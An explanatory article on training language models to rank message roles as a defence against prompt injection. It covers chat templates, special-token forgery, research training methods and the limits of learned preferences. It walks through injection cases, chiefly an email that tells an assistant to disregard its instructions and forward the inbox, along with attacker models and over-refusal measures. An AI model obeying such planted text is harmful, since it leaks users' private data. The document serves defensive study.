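# Role-weighting in language models as protection against prompt injection

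## What are message roles, and what is prompt injection?

Role-weighting trains a large language model to give more weight to instructions from some sources than from others. Most papers call it instruction hierarchy training. A model that runs inside a product receives text from the company that built the product, the person using it, and the strangers who wrote the web pages, emails and files that the product fetches. The product's software attaches a label, called a role, to each piece of text, and developers train the model to favour text in higher-ranked roles. The main purpose is to protect against prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source makes a model act against the instructions of a more trusted one.

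### From messages to a single sequence

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, which the software represents by an ID number. To produce a reply, the software adds the predicted token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model predicts a token that means stop. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text, then train it further on conversations to make a chat model. The chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to software for running open models.

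The separate messages on a user's screen are therefore a feature of the interface. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson in Hugging Face's course on agents, explains that the application joins all the messages so far into one prompt, and the model processes the whole prompt again for every reply. An email that the application fetched early in a conversation is normally still in the input many replies later and can affect the output.

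A chat template is the set of formatting rules for joining messages into one text. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool. For each message, the template typically writes an opening marker, the role name, the content and a closing marker. Many templates also add the opening of an assistant message at the end, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Without this opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because it generates text by continuing the text it is given.

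Templates differ from model to model. The Hugging Face guide includes examples from two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other's puts the speaker's role before each message. Either model would perform much worse with the other's markers, because each was trained on conversations in its own format.

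OpenAI publishes a more elaborate format, called harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It has five roles and splits what most people call the system prompt into two messages. The system message contains the model's identity, the date, the amount of reasoning to do and the built-in tools, while the developer message contains the application developer's instructions. In most other formats, one system message serves both purposes and states the model's task and rules. It usually comes first in the input. Tool messages contain whatever a search, a file, an email inbox or another program returned. In harmony, they have the tool's name in place of a role.

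The markers would be easy to fake if they were ordinary characters. Mistral, the company behind Mistral-7B, had this problem with its first tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens. According to Mistral's *Control Tokens*, the tokenizer encoded the markers like any other text, so a user could break the template by typing the same characters into a message. Later versions use special tokens, which Mistral calls control tokens. These are extra entries in the model's vocabulary that exist only as ID numbers, so no one can type them.

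*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is the single token 32001. When software encodes the same characters as ordinary text, they become six other tokens, so a typed marker looks identical to the real one on a screen but gives the model different input. This protects against forged markers only if the software encodes typed text correctly, and Willison warned that many implementations convert typed markers into the real special token. Since August 2023, Hugging Face's library has had a setting that prevents this.

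Even when the software works correctly, part of the role label is ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the special token usually marks only the boundary, and that the role name after it is the same token that appears when somebody writes "user" in a sentence. A model could still recover the true role every time by going back to the last special token and taking the word that follows it. But training does not guarantee that a model does this, and forged role markers exploit models that don't.

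### Who attaches the label, and what gives it force

The first version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, states that the application always sets a message's role and the model does not generate it. For example, the application can put every email the mail program returns in a tool message, and nothing written in the email can change that.

Training determines what the model does with the label. According to older documentation in Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, language models have no built-in handling for roles. A role name is one more token in the sequence, and it influences the reply only because the model learned from examples that different text tends to follow different roles. David C makes the same point about instructions and data in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the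 UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token, whichever of the two the preceding text was meant to be.

The role label records how text arrived, which does not always show who wrote it. When a user pastes a paragraph from a website into a chat, it goes in under the user role. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit in which an attacker's website slips instructions into the text that a visitor copies. Developers can cause the same problem when they build a summarising tool, because they commonly put the instruction to summarise and the document in a single message, which gives both the same role. Training a model on roles cannot help when the application gives trusted and untrusted text the same role. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace,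 Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper on role-weighting, recommends putting the instruction in the system message and the document in a separate user message.

### An email assistant under attack

Wallace and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with an email assistant. In the system message, the developer tells the model that it is an email assistant and lists three functions it can call to read, send and forward emails. The user then asks it to read the latest email.

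The model cannot open a mailbox, so it outputs short text in an agreed format that names the reading function and the email to read. The application recognises this as a function call, runs the function, and adds the result to the sequence as a tool message. The email is from Bob, who suggests meeting at ten in the morning. It also tells the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and forward everything in the inbox to Bob's address.

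The sequence now contains a system message, a user message, the model's function call and the email, and the model predicts what comes next. If the attack works, the model calls the forwarding function for one email, then for the next, and the application carries out each call. If the attack fails, the model tells the user that Bob would like to meet at ten and forwards nothing.

The request in the email is wrong only because of where it came from. The email contains no program code and exploits no bug in the mail software, and a good assistant would have sent the whole inbox to Bob if the user had asked. The role label is the only dependable sign of origin in the input, and that is a reason to train models on roles. OpenAI's order of authority ranks tool output lowest.

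The attack on the email assistant is an indirect prompt injection, since the hostile text arrives in tool output and its author needs no access to the assistant. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the hostile text, for instance to make a company's translation service do an unrelated job, or to extract a system message that the developer wanted to keep private. Direct injection mostly harms the developer, while indirect injection lets a stranger harm the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

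Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the model's training taught it to refuse, such as help with a scam. Wallace and colleagues note that such a request often conflicts only with the model's safety training, not with any earlier instruction in the input. Willison's test for prompt injection, as maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes it, is whether an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

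The line between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less clear in practice. Almost every chat product has a system message, so a user who talks a model out of a rule may be working against both the developer's instructions and the safety training. Older papers blur the line further by using "prompt injection" more broadly, as Greshake and colleagues do when they also apply it to getting round content restrictions. The distinction still matters for judging role-weighting, because a model could become much better at ignoring orders in emails without getting any better at refusing a dangerous request from its user.

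### From a translation trick to agents

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text model, to translate a passage that contained an order to output a taunt instead. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input as a command. Within days, people got a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

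Applications at that time combined the developer's instruction and the user's text into a single string and sent it to GPT-3. Willison wanted an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already had such slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. This is early evidence that separating untrusted text does little until a model has learned to treat it differently. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that his proposal looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

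Role markers reached a wide audience around March 2023. At the start of that month, OpenAI released ChatML, a format with explicit roles, together with its ChatGPT API, according to *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023).

Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches text by itself, an attacker can plant instructions on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send them in an email. Until then most people had pictured the attacker as somebody typing into the model. They tried such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built on GPT-4. Text hidden from the human reader of a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar when the user had that page open. They also described possible consequences, including theft of personal data, false summaries, and an email that makes an assistant send the same email on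 to others, like a computer worm. Their demonstrations are qualitative, so they show that such attacks can work, but not how often.

Prompt injection has become more dangerous as models have become able to do more. It can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent send mail, run code or spend money. An agent is a model that an application allows to act through tools over many steps. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with the agent's tools. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison's main complaint, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), was that the company had said so little about injection. OpenAI's security chief then addressed the risk in public. A year later, Edelman and colleagues still motivate their work with the example of an email that tells an agent to wire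 money to a stranger's bank account.

### How researchers count successful attacks

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. For the email assistant, the goal might be to get at least one private email to the attacker. The rate means little unless researchers state whether they count each attempt separately or count a task as broken if any of many attempts on it succeeds. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on the same task is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact number will differ, but the same model can have a rate of 2% per attempt and a far higher rate per task.

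A success rate can also be low because some test attacks ask for things the model would refuse to do for anybody, and those refusals aren't evidence about how it treats roles. Edelman and colleagues correct for this by also putting the same malicious request in the user's own message, then dividing the attack's success rate by the rate at which the model complies with the user. If a model complies 25% of the time when the request comes in a tool message and 50% of the time when it comes from the user, the plain success rate is 25% and the corrected rate is 50%.

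A model can also have a low attack success rate because it ignores legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues observe that a model that never followed instructions in lower roles would be safe from injection but bad at its job, since users' ordinary requests are also instructions in a lower role. Reports of attack success rates should therefore include a measure of over-refusal, which means refusing or ignoring a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one.

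Tests of prompt injection can use fixed or adaptive attacks. In a fixed test, researchers write the attacks in advance and do not change them in response to the model under test. Every model faces the same texts, which makes comparison easy, but developers can train against similar texts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, repeatedly revises the attack based on how the defended model behaves. David C expects real attackers to do this, and he warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an injection. A low success rate on a fixed test is good evidence that a model resists those particular texts, but it does not set an upper limit on how often a patient attacker could succeed.

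## How are models trained to give system text more weight?

### The policy behind the training

Developers must rank the roles before they can train a model to favour some over others. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) combines this order with the principle that the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues had no separate developer rank in 2024, because application developers then wrote the system message. OpenAI has since given developers their own role.

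The full policy is in the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), under the new version OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking, "fundamentally unchanged". The top rank is root. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec, so no message in a conversation has that rank. Guidelines are the lowest rank, weak defaults that context alone can override.

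Tool output effectively falls outside this ranking. Under the first Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model was to assume that tool outputs, attached files and quoted text contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information rather than orders. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the second major version as likewise placing untrusted data below every rank and ignoring it by default. The same presumably holds in the October 2026 version, since the chain of command has hardly changed and the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties.

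The words "by default" allow delegation. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps in a file, those steps carry authority because of the user's request.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy in the Spec and every instruction has an authority level. When two instructions have the same level, the model follows the later one.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026), however, describes Anthropic's usage policy and constitutional principles as a stack of tiers similar to OpenAI's.

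Publishing a policy does not make a model follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI said in October its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Putting the policy in the prompt also helps little. Wallace and colleagues tried a system message that listed the ranks and told the model to disregard lower-ranked attempts to override higher-ranked text, and it worked far less well than training.

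### The rule in symbols

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's policy a formal statement. They treat each role's instructions as a filter on the responses that the model could give. Let B(0) be the set of all possible responses. Number the roles from the top down, and let C(i) be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i. The set of allowed responses then shrinks one role at a time:

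B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if that intersection is not empty

B(i) = B(i−1), otherwise

The symbol ∩ means the responses that belong to both sets. A lower-ranked instruction therefore applies if at least one response can satisfy both it and everything ranked above it, and is ignored otherwise.

In OpenAI's example, the developer tells a maths tutor model to help without giving away the answer, and the user asks for just the answer. The developer's instruction limits the allowed set of responses to hints and first steps, while the user's instruction permits only solutions. No response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's instruction and offers a hint. If the user had asked for a hint in Spanish, the allowed set would have narrowed to Spanish hints. The rule therefore also forbids over-refusal, because refusing a compatible request falls outside the allowed set.

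Read literally, the formula treats all of a role's instructions as one block. If a user asked the tutor for the bare answer in Spanish, the model would ignore the request for Spanish as well as the request for the answer. Guo and colleagues surely intend to drop only the instructions that conflict, as they say in their prose.

A more serious problem appears with the email assistant from the previous section, where Bob's email suggests a meeting and also orders the assistant to forward him the whole inbox. Neither the system message nor the user has forbidden forwarding, and the system message lists it among the available functions. A response can both report the meeting time and forward the inbox, so the intersection is not empty. The rule therefore keeps only the responses that carry out Bob's order. Ranking Bob below the user makes no difference, because rank only matters when two instructions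 conflict.

Priority therefore needs a second rule, that text in tool output carries no authority. Under this rule, C(tool) always equals B(0), so nothing in an email can remove a response from the allowed set.

Even when Bob's order is disregarded, the allowed set still includes responses that report the email and forward the inbox, because neither the system message nor the user ruled them out. The model also has to treat a request to read an email as permission to do only that. People take this for granted with a human assistant, but a rule built only from constraints doesn't include this requirement. The training targets that Wallace and colleagues used in 2024 do include it, although they didn't write a formula.

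### Building examples from aligned and misaligned instructions

Wallace and colleagues first divide lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. An aligned instruction fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked text. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, a user's request for a good family car is aligned, as is a request to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction either opposes the higher-ranked text, like an order to sell a car for one dollar, or is unrelated to it, like a request to explain the Navier-Stokes equation. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only when it can't proceed by ignoring the instruction.

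This definition is stricter than the later formula, which would allow the sales assistant to explain the equation because no rule forbids it. The stricter definition also covers Bob's email, since forwarding an inbox has nothing to do with reading out one message.

The training examples need ideal responses. Wallace and colleagues generated them with context distillation, in which a model responds under one prompt and then learns to give the same response under a different prompt.

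For aligned instructions, the researchers used a method called context synthesis. They had a language model write a request with several parts, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use twenty lines". They put these pieces in messages of different rank, then trained the model being taught the hierarchy to respond as it would have if the whole request had been in the system message. This teaches the model to combine compatible instructions wherever they come from.

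For misaligned instructions, they used the opposite method, context ignorance, in which the target is the response the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Without Bob's order in the email, the assistant would have only reported the meeting time, so that becomes the target. This method supplies the limit on permission that the formula lacks, because an assistant that had never read the order would have had no reason to forward anything.

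The details depend on the type of application. For open-ended assistants, a language model wrote system messages containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick the model into breaking them. The training target was either the response without the trick or a response that obeyed the rule, which the researchers found by sampling repeatedly and having a separate model check each attempt. Where no sensible response was possible, the target was a refusal.

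For narrow tasks such as summarising or translating a text, Wallace and colleagues assumed that no instruction inside the text is aligned. In one training example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage is an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct response lists the main verbs in that instruction. To produce such responses, the researchers added a warning to the system message that any instructions in the text were only data. They discarded the cases in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway. Then they removed the warning and trained the model on the remaining responses, so that it would behave as though the warning were always present.

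For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues took existing examples of a model browsing the web and planted instructions in the search results. A second language model wrote these instructions, and they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it confused the model under attack. The training target for each altered example was the original response to the clean search results.

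For training, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction the model encountered while browsing or using tools as misaligned, even though their own definition allows a web page to contain an aligned one, such as a label that tells readers to click for a basketball score. This is the bluntest form of the second rule that the email assistant needs. It makes no exception for users who want the model to follow a page's instructions, and they list a finer treatment as future work.

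The last group of examples concerns attempts to extract the system message. The model should not comply with a request to repeat the message word for word, but it should honestly answer a harmless question, such as whether it has a browser. Under context ignorance, the model acts as if it had not seen something, so it will sometimes have to deny that the thing exists. In one example, the user asks what the first message in the chat was, and the target response falsely says that this question is the first message. Such denials are hard to reconcile with honesty, which is now one of the Spec's five values.

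Wallace and colleagues used these examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Supervised fine-tuning makes the target responses more probable by minimising the loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the target response y after the conversation x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates its own responses, a second model trained on human comparisons scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers mixed in ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities, and they trained a comparison model on those alone. They report one result for the whole procedure, so it is hard to tell how much each stage contributed.

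The researchers deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including all jailbreaks and all injections through tools other than the browser. The trained model resisted these better too, which they take as a sign that it had learned the ranking and not just the particular attacks.

### Reinforcement learning against a live attacker

OpenAI's later dataset, IH-Challenge, centres on reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes three problems with the obvious approach, which is to generate conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the model for following the right one. If the instructions are complicated, the model may fail because the task is hard, so the reward measures something other than how it handles roles. If another language model judges the responses, its mistakes affect the training, and the trained model can learn to exploit them. A model can also earn high rewards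 by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

Guo and colleagues designed the dataset around these problems. Each task starts with a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a grader, a short Python program that checks whether the response obeys the higher-ranked instruction. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", outputting valid JSON (a standard data format), or never revealing a certain PIN. Some tasks combine two to six of these. Others ask the model to find something in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and output it in a fixed form.

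A language model writes the skeletons, along with a few responses that should pass and a few that should fail. The researchers run each grader on these samples, discard any grader that misclassifies them, and review the remaining graders by hand.

The attacker can put text only in the slot. The instruction the model should follow never changes, so the grader stays valid whatever the attacker writes. The tasks must also stay easy under attack. If a task involved counting words, an attacker could win by supplying thousands of them, and the model would be practising counting instead of learning about roles.

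The slot stays empty until training, when an attacker model fills it. The attacker is a language model without safety guardrails. It receives the higher-ranked instructions and the goal of making the other model, the defender, break them. The attacker writes a message and submits it to a testing tool, which puts the message in the slot, runs the current version of the defender, grades the result and reports back. The attacker then revises and retests its message until it gives up or reaches its test limit. Its final message completes the training prompt.

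Training does not change the attacker, but its attacks still become harder because it gets feedback from a defender that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning with automatic checks but wrote their attacks in advance.

The defender, GPT-5-Mini, now produces several responses to the completed prompt. The grader scores them, and the researchers make a policy-gradient update. In its basic form, this moves the model's weights in the direction

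(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

for each response y. Here R is the response's score, b is a baseline such as the average score of all the responses to that prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. Responses that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely.

When the baseline b is the average of R over a prompt's responses, a prompt has no effect on training if every response passes or every response fails, because R equals b each time. The model therefore learns only from attacks that it resists sometimes but not always. This is a good reason to have an attacker that keeps looking for messages that still work some of the time.

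A separate set of tasks penalises over-refusal. In one, the system message gives the model a password and labels it as not confidential. The attacker rewrites a harmless request until it looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses, as it will if it has only learned to refuse whenever it sees the word "password". When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its average score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83. They also mixed in a small number of ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

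In every IH-Challenge attack task, a higher-ranked message states a rule and a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it. Bob's email involves no such conflict, because no rule forbids forwarding. The dataset therefore gives direct practice in the formal rule but not in the second rule, that tool text has no authority. GPT-5-Mini still became better at resisting injections in tool output after this training, which suggests that practice on explicit conflicts carries over. It is unclear how. The model may have learned to distrust lower-ranked text in general, or to recognise what an attempted override looks like. Recognising overrides would help much less against an injection that reads like an ordinary request.

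Guo and colleagues suggested that the next step was to train the attacker and defender at the same time. They suspected this would need automatic graders, because the two models could otherwise drift towards goals that have little to do with robustness. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play, meaning that it improves by competing against models in training. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses before release and to make its models more robust to prompt injection.

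### Training on pairs of responses

The other main method is preference optimisation, which shows the model a good and a bad response to the same prompt. This approach grew out of StruQ, a simpler method by Sizhe Chen and colleagues that uses special delimiter tokens to split the prompt into an instruction part and a data part, and fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in the data part. Wallace and colleagues point out that this is a ranking with two levels, in which the model should never follow instructions from the lower one. StruQ suits a program that summarises documents better than a chatbot that takes requests from users.

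SecAlign keeps the two parts but changes the training. Each example has a prompt with an injected instruction in the data part, a good response that carries out the legitimate instruction, and a bad response that carries out the injected one. SecAlign trains on both responses using preference optimisation, which makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one, whereas supervised fine-tuning would use only the good response.

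The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model, π(ref). Let y(w) be the good response and y(l) the bad one, for winner and loser. The margin is

Δ = log [π(y(w) | x) / π(ref)(y(w) | x)] − log [π(y(l) | x) / π(ref)(y(l) | x)]

The first term measures how much more probable the good response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the bad response. The loss is

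L = −log σ(β × Δ)

averaged over all the examples. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the margin. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one. Δ rises to about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

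The word "preference" comes from the method's original use, in which people chose between two responses. Role-weighting doesn't require anyone to choose, because the researchers planted the injection and already know which response is right. They can therefore produce many examples cheaply.

Bolliger and Jäger justify their use of DPO with SecAlign's finding that the gap in log-probability between good and bad responses was 2.8 times as large after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning alone. A larger gap on the training examples is encouraging, but researchers usually fix the pairs in advance, so training doesn't search for attacks that still work. Meta SecAlign, a later model family, applies the recipe to Meta's open-weight Llama models and gives untrusted data its own role.

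### Weighting violations by severity

Standard DPO treats every violation as equally bad. Bolliger and Jäger argue that it shouldn't, because a web page that overrides the platform's safety policy is more dangerous than one that overrides a user's request. Their version, from June 2026, has five levels, any two of which can conflict (ten pairs in all): the platform's rules (level 0), the developer's system prompt (1), settings for the individual user (2), the user's message (3), and data or tool output (4).

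They add one term to the loss:

L = −log σ(β × Δ − δ(i, j))

Here i is the level whose instruction the model should follow, and j is the lower-ranked level whose instruction conflicts with it. Training pushes towards a margin Δ of at least δ(i, j) / β between the good and the bad response, so a larger offset δ(i, j) means a wider target margin. With an offset of 0, the loss is standard DPO.

Bolliger and Jäger tried two formulas for the offset. The linear one, α × (j − i), depends only on how far apart the two levels are. The bilateral one, α × (j − i) × (4 − i), also grows with the rank of the level under attack. They set α to 0.3 and β to 0.1. When tool output overrides the platform's rules, the linear offset is 1.2 and the bilateral offset is 4.8. When the developer's prompt overrides the platform's rules, the offsets are 0.3 and 1.2.

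When tool output overrides the user's message, both offsets are 0.3, the smallest value any conflict receives. The attack on the email assistant is a conflict of this kind, so the bilateral formula gives it a sixteenth of the maximum weight. The rank of the overridden instruction is a poor measure of harm when an agent has access to private mail. A developer could fix this by adding a platform rule against sending private data to strangers, which would make the same injection an attack on level 0.

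The model first learns from about 10,000 examples to recognise the delimiters that mark the five levels, along with an extra signal in each token's encoding. It is then trained with DPO on about 8,700 examples, including harmless requests made to look suspicious, which discourage over-refusal. The model sees conflicts between distant levels before conflicts between neighbouring levels, which are harder to tell apart.

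Bolliger and Jäger evaluated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on a fixed test that covers all ten pairs. The first column of figures below shows the share of conflicts in which the model followed only the higher-ranked instruction, averaged over the pairs. The second shows the share of harmless requests that it refused.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless requests refused |
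| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then standard DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with linear offset | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with bilateral offset | 83.8% | 5.7% |

Most of the gain comes from DPO itself. The first two rows make it look somewhat larger than it is, because those models returned an empty response to about half of the conflict prompts. The bilateral offset adds only 2.4 percentage points to standard DPO, and each was trained only once, so that difference could be noise. The drop in over-refusal from 12.0% to 5.7% is better evidence for the offset. Bolliger and Jäger claim that the bilateral version beats the linear one on both measures, but in their own results the linear version refused fewer than half as many harmless requests.

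Conflicts between adjacent levels remained the hardest. The bilateral version resolved 97.5% of conflicts between tool output and the platform's rules, but only 71.9% of conflicts between adjacent levels, such as those between tool output and the user's message. Bolliger and Jäger did not test attacks designed against their method. They also excluded agents that take real actions and wrote platform rules that a judge can check from the text of a response alone. Their results therefore do not cover cases like the email assistant, where the harm comes from a function call.

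## What separates a learned preference from an enforced boundary?

All the training methods described so far change the probabilities of responses but rule none out, so a trained email assistant can still output the call that forwards the inbox, though less often. Training therefore produces a learned preference, a tendency in the model's outputs that other text in the input can strengthen or weaken.

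An enforced boundary is a restriction applied by a mechanism that untrusted text cannot influence. Suppose the developer removes the sending and forwarding functions from the email assistant. After reading Bob's email, the model might still output a call to forward the inbox, but the application would have no function to run, whatever Bob wrote.

Predicting whether a learned preference will hold requires knowing the attacker's text, whereas an enforced boundary holds regardless of the text. This difference is separate from how much protection each provides. A preference can hold in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and a boundary can be in the wrong place. For example, if a developer removed only an email assistant's forwarding function, an injection could still get the model to copy private emails into a new message. Because a boundary must hold even against texts that nobody has written yet, testing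 alone can't establish that something is a boundary, and somebody has to examine the mechanism that enforces it.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a standard description of a mechanism that can enforce a boundary, called a reference monitor. It stands between programs and the things they want to use, such as files, and allows or refuses each request according to a policy. It has to meet three requirements:

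- It is always invoked, so no request can go around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs under its control can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it applies the policy correctly.

The idea spread after *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set it out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. Existing systems could contain accidents, but their designers had assumed that nobody would attack on purpose. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who writes programs to take over the operating system. The panel saw little chance of securing a system by adding protection afterwards, which is roughly what developers do when they train a finished base model to respect roles.

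"Tiger teams" of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but Anderson also argued that a failed attempt would not have shown a system to be secure. The result depends on the team's skill, and nobody can know that it found every flaw. His argument is a little too strong as a claim about how likely a break-in is, since failure by good attackers is some evidence. But he is right that such a failure guarantees nothing, and the same applies to a model that has resisted every injection in a test.

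### Kernel mode and parameterised queries

An operating system relies on the processor to separate its core, the kernel, from ordinary programs. In kernel mode, the processor carries out any instruction, including those that control the disk or set which memory a program can use. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks such instructions. To read a file, a program has to make a system call, which switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel's code. The kernel then checks whether the program has permission.

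Kernel mode does well on the first two requirements because the processor checks every instruction and a program in user mode can't change the mode by itself. It does less well on the third. The processor's check is simple, but a modern kernel has millions of lines of code, and attackers do get in through its bugs. Anderson reported major flaws in the operating system of the Honeywell 6000 series that let a programmer get around its controls. Such bugs are departures from the design, though, and once engineers correct the faulty code, no program can get in that way, however it is written.

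Parameterised queries are the standard protection against SQL injection. A recruitment site, for example, sends the database a command with a placeholder where a candidate's name belongs, and sends the name separately instead of pasting it into the command. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, so if a visitor types SQL into the name field, the database searches for a candidate with that text as their name. David C stresses that this holds for any input.

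This boundary applies only if developers use parameters in every query, and one oversight leaves the site open. It also protects only the structure of the command, so a visitor can still type in somebody else's name.

### Testing the operating-system analogy

Wallace and colleagues argue for an instruction hierarchy by comparing a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, including those from strangers. They say computing solved this problem with levels of privilege, and solved SQL injection by not treating user input as privileged instructions. They propose a hierarchy of roles as the equivalent that language models lack.

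The analogy describes the ranking well, but it fails when the three requirements are applied to the trained model, starting with the first. The role labels are in the input whenever the model predicts a token, but the model has no separate, mandatory step for checking a request against them. How much the labels affect the prediction depends on everything else in the input.

Whether the model is tamper-proof depends on whether changing its inputs counts as tampering. An email can't alter the model's weights, but it does alter the numbers that the network combines with them, and the decision depends on both. A processor that worked this way would decide whether to refuse a privileged instruction partly on the basis of comments in the program. None of the network's billions of weights contains a rule about roles that an engineer could read and verify.

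Wallace and colleagues write that their models are probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and they treat outside safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action, as a complement to training. They do not claim to have built a kernel mode, and use the analogy to describe what they want the model to do. Readers who take it as a description of how the model works will overestimate the protection.

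The tokenizer enforces the role system's one real boundary by preventing forgery of special tokens, but this protects only the label. An attacker can't forge a system message but may still be able to write an email that the model obeys, even though it is correctly labeled as an email. StruQ has the same limit. *ResumeShield* (2026), which deals with injections in job applications, describes the approach as reserving delimiters and fine-tuning the model to respect them. The tokenizer can enforce the reservation, but the model's obedience is learned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

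### A toy model of the preference

A small formula shows why the difference matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any model. Let the chance that a model follows an injected instruction be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(r − a))

Here r is the advantage that training gives the higher role, and a is the pull of the attacker's text. When r and a are equal, the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each extra unit of a multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

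| | a = 0 | a = 5 | a = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 6 | 0.25% | 27% | 88% |
| r = 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 12% |

Suppose a developer tests only with texts that have a pull of 0. Raising r from 6 to 10 reduces the measured success rate by a factor of more than 50, which looks like a solved problem. An attacker who finds a text with a pull of 12 is back at 88%. Training raises r, and the attacker then chooses a. (Which features of a text raise its pull is the subject of a later section.)

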